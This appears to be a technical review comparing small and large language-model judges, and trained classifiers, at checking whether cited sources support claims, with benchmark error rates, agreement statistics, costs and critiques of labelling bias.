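| Judge | Support: false acceptance | Support: false rejection | Support: drift (points) | Relevance: false acceptance | Relevance: false rejection | Relevance: drift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.4% | 47.0% | −6.7 | 5.4% | 24.8% | −18.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.6% | 19.1% | +4.3 | 7.8% | 28.7% | −21.2 |
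| GPT-5-mini | 4.9% | 33.0% | −2.1 | 12.4% | 14.1% | −8.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.9% | 18.3% | +8.0 | 23.3% | 15.4% | −7.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.4% | 20.0% | +4.8 | 8.5% | 39.2% | −29.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0% | 45.2% | −6.7 | 5.4% | 29.7% | −22.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 36.5% | −4.6 | 0.8% | 46.1% | −36.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 32.2% | −3.5 | 6.2% | 22.4% | −16.5 |

Every judge is stricter than the gold labels on relevance. The only lenient judges on support are three small ones, GPT-5.4-mini, Haiku and Flash Lite. Size alone doesn't explain the leniency, though, because GPT-5-mini is also small and is slightly strict.

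Leung and colleagues conclude that the judges' main failure on support is rejecting good citations, and that they rarely let an edited claim through. With results pooled, the eight judges wrongly rejected 31% of the supported claims and accepted only 6% of the unsupported ones. They rejected about 86% of the subtlest edits, such as wrong attributions and partial truths, and nearly all of the negated claims.

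For Haiku, that summary is a bit misleading. The benchmark has more than four times as many unsupported claims as supported ones, so even a modest false acceptance rate produces many wrong passes. Haiku wrongly passed 53 claims and wrongly rejected 23. The figures for each kind of edit pool all eight judges, so they don't show whether Haiku missed more of the subtle edits than Opus did. They also leave out the unedited claims whose pages don't support them, which are the errors a judge is most likely to encounter in ordinary use.

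The unusual mix of claims also affects which judge scores best. Opus is more accurate than Haiku on this benchmark, at 91.7% to 87.8%, largely because most of the claims are unsupported and Opus is good at rejecting those. If both judges kept the same error rates on a report with 1,000 claims, 800 of them supported, Haiku would accept 21 unsupported claims and reject 160 supported ones, for an accuracy of 82%. Opus would accept only 6 unsupported claims but reject 257 supported ones, for an accuracy of 74%. At these error rates, Haiku is more accurate whenever more than about 38% of the claims are supported.

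Balanced accuracy results are similar, with Flash Lite at 0.856, Haiku at 0.848, Opus at 0.824 and Sonnet at 0.805. On this evidence, there is no reason to pay for Opus to compare generators, but there is a fairly good reason to pay for it to stop unsupported claims from reaching readers, since Haiku lets through about three and a half times as many as Opus.

Both calculations use only 115 supported claims, so the margin of error is about 7 points on Haiku's false rejection rate and 9 points on Opus's.

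### Overlapping intervals and equal judges

The 95% intervals for F1 on support all overlap, and Leung and colleagues infer that the judges are statistically indistinguishable. But the overlap doesn't show that the judges are equally good. The intervals are compatible with either no difference between Haiku and Opus or an F1 lead of 0.1 for Opus, which many users would care about.

Comparing separate intervals is also a weak way to look for a difference when all the judges graded the same claims. A paired test is better because it counts only the claims that one judge got right and the other got wrong. Haiku made 76 errors on support and Opus made 52. The evidence for a difference is weakest if they never erred on the same claim, in which case exactly one of them was wrong on 128 claims. If the two were equally accurate, each would be expected to make about 64 of those errors, with a standard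 deviation of about 6. Haiku's 76 is about two standard deviations above that, and a gap at least that large would happen by chance roughly 4% of the time.

Haiku and Opus differ much more clearly in leniency. Haiku made 53 of their 68 wrong acceptances, a split that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two judges are therefore distinguishable on support, even though their F1 scores are close. Sonnet and Opus, which made 55 and 52 errors, are not distinguishable, at least in accuracy.

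This arithmetic understates the uncertainty, because many of the claims share a topic or a cited page, and all of them come from the benchmark's only document, which was written and edited in one way. A second document could easily change the order of the closely ranked judges.

### Labels and prompts that favour some judges

Two of the eight judges, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4.6, were also among the six models that helped make the labels. GPT-5-mini has the best F1 on relevance, and Opus 4.6 has the best F1 on support. Leung and colleagues argue that the overlap does not drive their findings, because the two models are at opposite ends of the price range and because the cases settled by humans allow a comparison that doesn't depend on the labelling models.

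GPT-5-mini and Opus were among the six models that labelled the data, so on the 870 unanimous decisions the gold label is the answer they gave. If they gave the same answers when tested, they could not have been marked wrong on any of those decisions, while Haiku and Sonnet could. The size of this advantage is hard to estimate, since it depends on how often all six labelling models were wrong together and the reviewer didn't notice. It is one more reason to treat a 0.04 lead in F1 with caution. The comparison between Haiku and Sonnet is cleaner, because neither helped with the labels.

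A more serious problem with the relevance results is that the prompt requires the judge to check both whether the page discusses the same topic as the claim and whether it provides "supporting information" for it. A page on the right topic with the wrong facts meets only the first condition. The worked example of the Taylor series counts such a page as relevant, but a judge that takes the prompt literally could reasonably mark it irrelevant.

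This would explain why Sonnet accepted only 1 of the 129 irrelevant pages but rejected 228 of the 495 relevant ones. A model that couldn't identify a page's topic would make errors in both directions. Sonnet seems instead to have applied a stricter definition of relevance than the reviewer did, and Haiku, which rejected 194 relevant pages, probably did something similar. Their low relevance scores are therefore weak evidence of low ability. A prompt that asked separately whether a page is on topic and whether it supports the claim could change the ranking.

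Truncated pages may be another reason all eight judges were so strict. In the original pipeline, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to its first 5,000 characters for the relevance check. If the later benchmark kept that cut, the judges often could not have seen the supporting information on long pages.

### Rankings on the disputed cases

Leung and colleagues also scored the judges using only the 378 decisions where the labelling models had disagreed. All eight judges scored lower on relevance. GPT-5-mini still ranked first but fell from 0.908 to 0.832, and Sonnet fell from 0.700 to 0.420. On support, GPT-5.4-mini rose from 0.671 to 0.780 and moved into first place, while Opus fell from 0.750 to 0.672. Haiku and Flash Lite also improved.

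A decision counts as disputed only if the labelling models disagreed about it, so at least one of them was wrong about each disputed case. Choosing cases this way lowers the scores of the labelling models, including Opus and GPT-5-mini, but not those of Haiku, Sonnet or GPT-5.4-mini. The results on this subset are therefore not good evidence that small judges do better on hard cases. The full benchmark is biased towards Opus and the disputed subset against it, so neither gives a fair estimate of its lead over Haiku.

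F1 also depends on the share of claims that are supported. The judge in the earlier example, which accepts everything, would have an F1 of 0.31 if 18.4% of the claims were supported and 0.67 if half were. The disputed claims may well include a larger share of supported ones, since a plainly false claim is unlikely to divide six models. If so, lenient judges would get a higher F1 on them without judging any better. The three judges that improved on support are the same three that were lenient on the full set, which fits this explanation.

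The disputed cases show that the labels are less certain than a single F1 score implies. Between pairs of labelling models, kappa on support averaged 0.67 and ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. The tested judges' kappas against the gold labels ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. The judges therefore agreed with the gold labels about as well as the labelling models agreed with one another, and a judge could hardly be expected to do much better.

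GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 93.6% of the decisions, the highest agreement of any pair, although one cost 14 times as much as the other. The lowest agreement was 76.9%, between GPT-5.4-mini and Sonnet. GPT-5.4-mini passed 49.2% of the items it judged and Sonnet passed 28.4%, so much of their disagreement comes from a difference in strictness.

### Haiku's leniency in other tests

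Two other studies also find that Haiku misses more errors than Sonnet, though neither tests citations. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) had judges mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answer supplied. Haiku 4.5 was right on 94.8% and Sonnet 5 on 96.8%. With a basic prompt, Haiku's few errors were mostly passing wrong answers, while Sonnet's were mostly failing correct ones.

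Comparing an answer with an answer key is easier than searching a page for support, so the high accuracy is weak evidence of how well the judges grade grounding. The labels also favor the judges, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the judges' own majority verdict for 553 of the 600 answers and decided only the other 47 by hand.

The task in Kwon's *FACTWASH* (2026) is closer to grounding. AI assistants often store short notes about past conversations, and a note can turn "someone said Alice was promoted" into a plain statement that Alice was promoted. Kwon gave judges 44 real notes with their sources, 20 of which were bad. Haiku 4.5 caught 6 of the bad notes and flagged no good ones. Sonnet 5 caught 10 and flagged one good note.

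With only 20 bad notes, the gap between 6 and 10 could be chance. Haiku's 14 misses are still worrying, particularly because it caught 24 of 26 on another set, where the phrasing was deliberately unusual. A judge that does well on errors made for a test may do much worse on errors that arise naturally, and most of the errors in the PwC benchmark were made for the test.

A personal project, *Citation faithfulness*, compares Haiku and Sonnet on citations that nobody had altered. An AI system writes a wiki from saved articles, and for each sentence that cites an article, both judges grade whether the article supports it fully, partly or not at all. They gave the same verdict on 92 of 103 sentences, or 89%. Both passed most sentences, so they would have agreed on roughly 72% by chance, and kappa is about 0.6.

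Of the 11 disagreements, 9 were between "supported" and "partly supported", and Haiku gave the more generous verdict in 7. In one, the wiki claimed that a certain kind of error appears in production rather than during development, but the source described a way of catching such errors during development. Sonnet caught this discrepancy, but Haiku missed it. Sonnet also wrongly passed a sentence about a company's compliance features, even though its explanation acknowledged that the specific features listed were not in the source.

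This evidence is weak because there are no gold labels, both judges come from the same developer, and their explanations suggest that they often read a summary of the article instead of the article. The project also plans to save money by running Haiku alone (14 cents for the 103 sentences, against 40 for Sonnet) and sending only the disagreements to Sonnet, but finding the disagreements requires running Sonnet on every sentence.

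Haiku sometimes agrees with other judges more than Sonnet does. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* compared judges on whether an AI agent had asserted a false fact. In its November 2026 runs, Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of 0.859 with the majority of three judges from different developers, compared with 0.830 for Sonnet 4.6. The kappa between Haiku and Sonnet was 0.784. Human labels for the study are still pending.

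### The current Claude models

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the current models on a task closer to grounding than those in kikuziro's comparison on Qiita. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 graded security reports against an inventory of a made-up computer system, though they also had to check that the reports left out nothing important. The researchers planted the flaws themselves, so they knew the right verdict for every report.

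When the judges worked through a checklist of yes-or-no questions, model size hardly mattered. Their answers to individual questions matched 97.0% to 98.1% of the time, over 4,806 questions. With a checklist improved using labelled examples, Sonnet and Opus each caught all 72 flawed reports and passed 30 of the 36 correct ones, while Haiku caught 71 and passed 29.

The models diverged when Asgari and colleagues replaced the checklist with ratings from 1 to 5 for groundedness, completeness and usefulness, and passed a report only if it got top marks on all three. Haiku then passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. Haiku was by far the strictest here, although it had been lenient on support in the PwC benchmark. The two tests differed in model, task and scale, so the cause is unclear. Because Haiku is not always lenient, its bias needs to be measured before a user corrects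 for it.

The near-perfect agreement on checklists may not carry over to citation checking either. Many of the checklist questions named the fact to look for, such as whether the report places the exposed payroll files on the right storage account. A citation judge has to work out for itself which detail of a claim the page might fail to support. The test set was also small. Asgari and colleagues ran two human-labelled grounding benchmarks, but the results they give for those use Sonnet as the judge. The PwC results for the older models are still the best published starting point for choosing between Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 to check citations.

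## Where small judges fall behind larger ones

Haiku 4.5 scored nearly as well as Opus 4.6 on the PwC citations, where each judge checked one claim against one page. The gaps between small and large judges are much wider in other tests, especially for the smallest open models and for borderline cases. Only some of those tests measure grounding. In the others, the judge compares an answer with a reference answer or classifies a piece of conversation, so the results are weaker evidence of how well it would check claims against a source.

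### How far small judges have caught up

In 2024, it made sense to use the largest judge available. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had nine models answer 400 trivia questions, then had eleven language models and two simple text-matching programs grade the answers. The graders had a list of correct answers but no source to read, so the study did not test grounding. It measured agreement with people by Scott's pi, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters scored 0.87 to 0.88, against 0.96 for human graders. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.77, Llama 3 8B 0.59 and Gemma 2B 0.26. A program that only checked whether the correct answer appeared in the response scored 0.64, higher than both Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B.

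Newer small models do far better. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 judges with three human annotators on 1,994 answers to questions about documents. These judges also graded against reference answers, without seeing the documents. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.801. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's kappa with the annotators was 0.777, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4's 0.768. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, reached 0.749, compared with 0.723 for GPT-4.

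Han and colleagues conclude that training matters more than size. That is fair across the whole list of models, where the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 beats a Llama model fifteen times as large. But size looks more important among models from the same family. The kappas below come from their full results.

| Family | Smallest tested | Middle | Largest tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.730 | 70B: 0.798 | 405B: 0.790 |
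| Qwen2.5 | 7B: 0.532 | 32B: 0.753 | 72B: 0.785 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 0.560 | 12B: 0.686 | 27B: 0.812 |
| GPT-4.1 | mini: 0.703 | | full: 0.792 |
| GPT-4o | mini: 0.709 | | full: 0.728 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Flash-Lite: 0.727 | | Flash: 0.769 |
| GPT-OSS | 20B: 0.765 | | 120B: 0.756 |

The smallest model has the lowest kappa in six of the seven families. Most of the gains from size come below about 70 billion parameters, and Llama does no better at 405 billion. A smaller model is therefore likely to be somewhat worse than a larger one from the same developer, but users can often find a small model that beats another developer's large one.

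Han and colleagues also sort the judges into tiers, and Mistral NeMo 12B is the only open model of 14 billion parameters or fewer in the top tier. I wouldn't put much weight on that cutoff. To reach the top tier, a judge's kappa had to be no more than one standard deviation below the human average, and that standard deviation was calculated from only three pairs of annotators. Qwen2.5-32B reached the top tier with a kappa of 0.753, while Qwen3-4B missed it with 0.749.

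### Very small open models

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) is the most detailed test of very small judges. It covered 16 open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on ten benchmarks. On eight of these, the judge received a question, a reference answer and another model's solution, and marked the solution correct or incorrect. Most judges did this twice, once with a one-word verdict and once with up to 8,192 tokens allowed for reasoning. A program supplied the gold labels by comparing final answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over three mathematics benchmarks and over three general ones, which test common sense, pronoun resolution and popular misconceptions.

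| Judge | Maths, one word | General, one word | Maths, reasoning | General, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 96% | 86% | 93% | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 86% | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 59% | 94% | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B | 97% | 75% | 94% | 86% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 76% | 63% | 87% | 71% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38% | 47% | 67% | 63% |

The two models of about a billion parameters are too inaccurate to use. Above that size, the model family and the task matter more than the parameter count. When giving one-word verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 are about equally accurate on mathematics, so testing on mathematics alone would not distinguish them. On general questions, accuracy is 37 points lower than on mathematics for Qwen2.5-7B and about 9 points lower for Phi-4.

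Much of the 37-point gap comes from the one-word format, and with reasoning the gap shrinks to 14 points. Qwen3-4B gains even more from reasoning on a benchmark where the judge must work out what a pronoun refers to, with accuracy rising from 71% to 95%. Reasoning often hurts slightly on mathematics, where the judge mainly has to compare two numbers. Laddha and colleagues found that a judge's reasoning sometimes followed the plausible steps of a wrong solution and ended in the wrong verdict.

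Errors in the gold labels may exaggerate the remaining gap. On HellaSwag, the hardest benchmark, three Phi-4 models and three Qwen3 models all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% with reasoning. Wrong labels are a likelier explanation for this shared limit than lack of ability, because the six judges differ in size and all had the correct option in front of them. The labelling program marks a solution incorrect when it can't find the final answer, so a judge that finds the correct answer and accepts the solution is scored as wrong. Laddha and colleagues report that 60–65% of the three best judges' errors came from accepting answers labelled wrong, which mislabelling would explain as well as leniency would.

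One of the other two benchmarks, SummEval, is closer to a test of grounding. Laddha and colleagues had the judges rate summaries for consistency with the source article, then compared the ratings with those of human experts. Phi-4 had a rank correlation of 0.56, Qwen3-14B 0.52 and Qwen3-4B 0.50, so the smallest of the three was only slightly worse. But Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, got only 0.34, even though it had slightly outscored Qwen3-4B at checking one-word answers. Success at comparing answers therefore does not reliably predict success at checking a summary against its source.

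Small judges can also be more sensitive to prompt wording. Telling the judges to be lenient cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 87% to 77%, but changed Qwen3-14B's by only 0.1 percentage points.

*SLMJury* includes no large judge, so it can't show how far these models are behind Opus or GPT-6 Astra. The sentence labels collected by Zhang and colleagues give a rough idea of where size starts to matter for grounding. On DiverSumm, the benchmark with the most labelled sentences, Qwen3-4B made many more errors than Qwen3-8B, which did as well as Qwen3-32B.

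### Two sizes of the same judge

Comparisons between unrelated models mix the effect of size with that of training. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) come closer to isolating size in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging*. They work at the call-centre software company Dialpad and tested two decision models, Clef and OpenJev, each in versions with 27 billion and 9 billion parameters. A decision model receives a question with a fixed set of allowed answers and returns a probability for each one instead of writing text.

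The smaller versions of Clef and OpenJev were only 3 to 5 points less accurate than the larger versions at ordinary classification, such as choosing the reason for a call from a list. On judging tasks, their average agreement with GPT-6.1 Sol, a larger model that served as the reference, was less than half as high. It fell from 0.45 to 0.18 for Clef and from 0.43 to 0.14 for OpenJev. Two decision models with 4 billion parameters scored 0.10 and 0.05.

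Those averages cover several kinds of judging, including choosing the better of two responses and checking whether an automated agent followed its instructions. One part of the study tests grounding by having the judges rate 1,914 summaries and lists of action items from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to a call transcript. The table gives each judge's rank correlation with two reference models and the average difference between its ratings and Sol's.

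| Judge | Correlation with GPT-6.1 Sol | Correlation with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Difference from Sol's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenJev (27B) | 0.62 | 0.61 | +0.75 |
| OpenJev-Flash (9B) | 0.11 | 0.13 | +1.05 |
| Clef (27B) | 0.46 | 0.50 | +0.16 |
| Clef-Flash (9B) | 0.30 | 0.33 | +0.29 |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 0.51 | 0.51 | +0.85 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.20 | 0.19 | +1.03 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.10 | −0.08 | +1.00 |
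| GPT-6 Luna | 0.74 | 0.70 | +0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.55 | 0.61 | −0.43 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.33 | +0.95 |

On faithfulness, the smaller Clef's correlation is about two thirds of the larger Clef's, while the smaller OpenJev's is less than a fifth of the larger OpenJev's. Size clearly matters here, but how much depends on the model. On a five-point scale, several of the weakest judges rate the texts about a point higher than Sol does. They probably give nearly everything top marks, which would explain why their ratings hardly vary with Sol's.

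These figures are also the closest available to a published grounding test of Haiku 5.5. Haiku does much better than the small open models but worse than Luna, which costs about the same per request. Luna leads by 0.19 when Sol is the reference and by 0.09 when Sonnet is, so some of its lead may come from having the same developer as Sol. Haiku is stricter than Sol, as it was than the larger Claude models when Asgari and colleagues had it give ratings from 1 to 5.

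Laskar and colleagues had no human ratings of these texts, and agreement between the two reference models' ratings was only moderate, averaging 0.62 across the judging tasks. The near-zero correlations still probably reflect poor judging, since a competent judge's ratings should correlate at least somewhat with those of one of the reference models.

A cheap model can also match a large one on grounding. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tests Jev, the cheap classifier from Rao and Callison-Burch's study of shared errors, on claims drawn from retrieved passages. Jev scored 0.56 points lower than Astra, a frontier model that scored 73.83. With an earlier version of Astra's prompt, Jev scored slightly higher than Astra. A difference that a small change in wording can reverse doesn't justify paying for the larger model, although the comparison covers only one frontier family.

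### Borderline items

A small judge may agree with a large one on most items and still disagree badly on the difficult ones. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) gives a clear example with the nano, mini and full versions of GPT-5.4. Each judge read a conversation in which a model had written the user's next message, and decided whether that message was a genuine reply to what the assistant had just said, which is a different task from grading factual grounding.

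The researchers put together 965 items, a large share of them difficult. They chose many of the items so that nano's yes and no verdicts would be balanced.

| Judges compared | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Mini and full model | 90.9% | 0.722 |
| Nano and full model | 73.2% | 0.366 |
| Nano and mini | 72.8% | 0.373 |

Nano accepted 37.9% of the messages, mini 22.4% and the full model 18.1%. The items were selected by nano's verdicts, which probably made nano look more lenient than it usually is. On all 7,815 items, nano accepted 26.6% and mini 18.5%, a smaller gap.

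Human reviewers, who saw none of the judges' verdicts, also agreed most with mini. On a set of hard items, mini's kappa with the reviewers was 0.688, compared with 0.481 for the full model and 0.255 for nano. The set deliberately included items on which nano and the full model disagreed, which put those two at a disadvantage, much as the disputed PwC citations did for the labelling models. These scores therefore don't show that mini is better than the full model. But the selection doesn't fully explain nano's low score, because on a more typical set without this problem, nano scored 0.354 and mini 0.766.

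Nano was also more lenient with some models than with others. On one set of conversations, the share of GPT-OSS-120B's replies judged genuine fell from 43.0% to 16.1% when mini replaced nano as the judge, while the shares for Qwen models stayed about the same or rose slightly. Subtracting a constant from nano's scores would therefore not have corrected them, and a ranking based on them would have been wrong. If grounding judges behave the same way, the cheapest model in a range could unfairly favour some generators, even if it doesn't favour its own family.

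Larger judges don't always agree with people more than smaller ones do on borderline grounding claims. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast with two annotators, who labelled about 100 claims each. The three judges matched one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and the second on 80% to 90%. Grok, one of the cheaper models, agreed least with both. But GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. Whether those rejections are mistakes depends on how much overstatement the user will tolerate.

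### Subtle errors from strong generators

A judge can look good because the generator makes obvious mistakes. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, tested grounding on short texts written from a knowledge graph, a list of facts that each have a subject, relation and object. They labelled 110 texts by T5-large, an older model trained for this task, and 110 by Nemotron-3-Ultra, a recent model with 550 billion parameters. Two cheap judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, then answered yes-or-no questions about whether each text was faithful to the graph.

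| | T5-large | Nemotron-3-Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful texts, by human label | 14 | 9 |
| DeepSeek: flagged / correctly flagged | 21 / 11 | 6 / 1 |
| GLM: flagged / correctly flagged | 14 / 11 | 2 / 0 |
| DeepSeek: kappa | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| GLM: kappa | 0.75 | −0.03 |

DeepSeek agreed with the human label on 97 of the 110 texts (88%) for each generator. Its kappas are so different because the agreement expected by chance differs. Humans labeled 101 of Nemotron's texts "faithful" and DeepSeek labeled 104 "faithful", so chance agreement is about 87% and 88% is hardly an improvement. On T5's texts, chance agreement is only 73%.

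As with judge A, kappa falls when errors become rarer, even if the judge is just as good at finding them. If only 1% of a generator's texts were unfaithful, DeepSeek's error rates for T5 would give a kappa of about 0.11. The judge would still find most of the unfaithful texts, but it would wrongly flag a much larger number of faithful ones.

However, the rarity of unfaithful texts explains only a small part of the drop in kappa in this study. Nemotron had 9 unfaithful texts, not many fewer than T5's 14. If the judges had made errors at the same rates on Nemotron's texts as on T5's, DeepSeek's kappa would have been about 0.48 and GLM's about 0.71. Kappa fell mainly because the judges missed nearly all of Nemotron's unfaithful texts.

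T5 often misspelled names or reversed relations, and the judges usually noticed. Nemotron's errors were all elaborations, meaning plausible details that the graph didn't contain, and the judges caught only one of the twelve elaborations across both generators. A user relying on these judges would think Nemotron far more faithful than T5, since DeepSeek flagged 6 of Nemotron's texts and 21 of T5's. Human annotators found errors in 9 of Nemotron's texts and 14 of T5's, a difference that could easily be chance.

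The sample is so small that catching one of nine errors is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from almost zero to 48%. One person labelled the texts, and a second reviewed the disputed cases with access to the judges' explanations. Seeing them may have moved some labels towards the judges' verdicts. Any error that both the annotator and the judges missed was not counted, so the real detection rates could be lower.

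The study also doesn't show that a larger judge would do better, because both judges were cheap models with their reasoning switched off. In Kwon's test of notes written by AI assistants, even Sonnet 5 missed half of the naturally occurring errors. A larger judge may therefore help less with plausible additions than its scores on planted errors suggest.

### Long sources and claims that need inference

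A judge might also struggle when the evidence is deep in a long document, or when no single sentence states the claim. For example, a report might say that a factory opened in 2011 and, ten pages later, that it closed after nine years. The claim that it closed in 2020 is grounded, but the judge has to find both facts and add the numbers.

There seems to be no published study in which small and large general models check the same claims against both short and long versions of a source. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, had judges grade whether answers were correct, which is a different task from searching the document for support. On 150 answers, every judge tested had a kappa above 0.91 with human graders, and the best one, Qwen3.6-Plus, cost much less than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. This high agreement is little evidence of how well a small judge would find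 one relevant sentence in 100 pages.

There is more evidence about reasoning, mostly from mathematics. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares four open models with two frontier models at checking human-graded proofs. The smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate, but up to 25% less consistent with themselves. Running the same check again may give a different answer, so a single verdict is less reliable than a user would expect from the judge's average accuracy.

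Specialised prompts, each aimed at a particular kind of mistake, raised the smaller models' accuracy by up to 9.1% and their consistency by up to 15.9%. With these prompts, Qwen3.5-35B performed about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen3.5-35B is well above the 14-billion-parameter limit for a small judge, though, so the result may not carry over to the smallest models.

One similar result for grounding comes from *ThinknCheck* (2026), which tested a compact model trained specifically to check claims. It reports that writing out its reasoning before the verdict made the model 20.6 points more accurate than a version that gave only the verdict. This result and the gains in *SLMJury* are a good reason to test a small judge with reasoning switched on before concluding that claims like the factory's closing date need a larger model.

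## Small models trained only to check grounding

Most of the judges described so far are general models that follow a written prompt. A classifier is instead trained only to output a number for how well a passage supports a sentence. These models usually have between a hundred million and a few billion parameters. They can't follow new instructions, and most can't explain their scores, but a developer can run one very cheaply on a single graphics card.

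### From source to verdict

Many of these models can take in only a few hundred words at once. RoBERTa, a 2019 model that several checkers use as their base, stops at 512 tokens. A typical checker handles a longer source in four steps:

1. It splits the source into passages.
2. It pairs each passage with the sentence under test and gives each pair a score between 0 and 1.
3. It keeps the highest score.
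4. It passes the sentence if that score is above a threshold, usually 0.5.

Suppose the sentence "The tower is 330 metres tall" is checked against three passages and scores 0.03, 0.96 and 0.10. It passes because the maximum is 0.96. The other two scores rightly don't count against it, because most of a document is unrelated to any given claim.

The method fails when the evidence for a claim is split between two passages. In the earlier factory example, one passage gives only the opening year, 2011, and the other says only that the factory closed after nine years. They might score 0.15 and 0.30, in which case the checker uses the maximum, 0.30, and rejects the grounded claim that the factory closed in 2020. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because neither passage supports the claim by itself. Splitting the claim into parts wouldn't help either, because no passage states the closing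 year.

Taking the maximum also makes unsupported claims more likely to pass when the source is long. If each irrelevant passage has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold, and these errors are independent, an unsupported claim checked against 50 passages has about a 39% chance of passing (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). And if the last page corrects an error on the first, the correction can't lower the score that a claim repeating the error gets from the first page.

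### MiniCheck and LLM-AggreFact

The best-known checker of this kind comes from *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024). Earlier checkers tended to miss one wrong detail in a claim with several facts, and they performed poorly when the evidence spanned more than one sentence. The researchers used GPT-4 to write training examples that targeted both weaknesses.

In one method, the researchers split a human-written claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing all the sentences, which supports the claim, and others that each left out one sentence and so usually don't support it. The second method started from real documents. GPT-4 summarised part of a document, and the researchers removed one sentence at a time from that part to see which facts in the summary lost their support.

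This produced 14,000 examples. The training set also includes 21,000 from ANLI, an existing dataset for testing whether one text follows from another. The synthetic documents average fewer than 200 words, so the model is trained to combine nearby sentences, which does not prepare it for the factory claim.

To test the result, the researchers assembled LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of ten datasets in which people had labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. The score is balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets.

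| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost of checking 13,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 (770M) | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 |
| AlignScore (355M) | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6% | $4.75 |
| Same base model as MiniCheck-FT5, trained on ANLI alone | 61.4% | $0.24 |

The last row shows how much the training data matters. The model in that row is the same size as MiniCheck-FT5 and was trained on more than four times as many examples, but it scored 13 points lower.

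The 400-fold saving over GPT-4 is out of date. Haiku 5.5 would check the same 13,000 claims for about $5, at the 0.04 cents per judgment worked out earlier. The real cost would probably be lower, because that estimate assumes 3,000 input tokens and most of the benchmark's documents are much shorter. MiniCheck is still about twenty times cheaper on that estimate, but a saving of about $5 is too small to affect most users' choice of judge.

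Tang and colleagues also tested whether splitting claims into single facts improves accuracy. Splitting raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck-FT5's by 1.4, and it required two to four times as many checks. These results are a good reason not to split by default, but they apply less to long reports, because the benchmark has no claims whose evidence is far apart.

### The leaderboard in November 2026

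Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger specialised checker from Bespoke Labs, led the benchmark's public ranking when it opened. It beat much bigger general models, which LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* attributes to careful selection of training data. The ranking also added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth.

Specialised checkers no longer lead. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that, as of 15 November 2026, decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, held the top five places with scores from 78.5 to 79.5. Bespoke Labs was first again, this time with a decision model, nimble-v4-max. Its 27 billion parameters are too many for it to count as small, but the 9-billion-parameter version scores only 1.7 points lower.

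MiniCheck's 74.7 covers only the original ten datasets, so it isn't directly comparable with these averages. On those ten, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4 and the 9-billion-parameter version 76.7. The best single model of late 2026 therefore leads MiniCheck, a 770-million-parameter model from 2024, by less than 4 points. About two fifths of that lead comes from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia sentences and their citations, where nimble-v4-max scores 87.1 and MiniCheck 72.2. On CNN news summaries, MiniCheck scores 69.9, higher than any of the top five, although that dataset has only 57 unsupported claims.

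Scores on part of the benchmark may be impossible to improve. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, MiniCheck scored 59.0 in 2024, and the current leaders score between 59.0 and 60.6. Unreliable labels would explain why such different models all score barely above guessing.

Hobbs and Hinson sell a checker that combines three models and scored 79.51, level with the leader. Their measurements of the separate models are more useful here. They compared two commercial decision models with a general frontier model on a sample of 2,992 claims, but they don't name any of these models.

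| Model used alone | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 32.2% | 10.5% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 33.4% | 11.0% | 77.8% |
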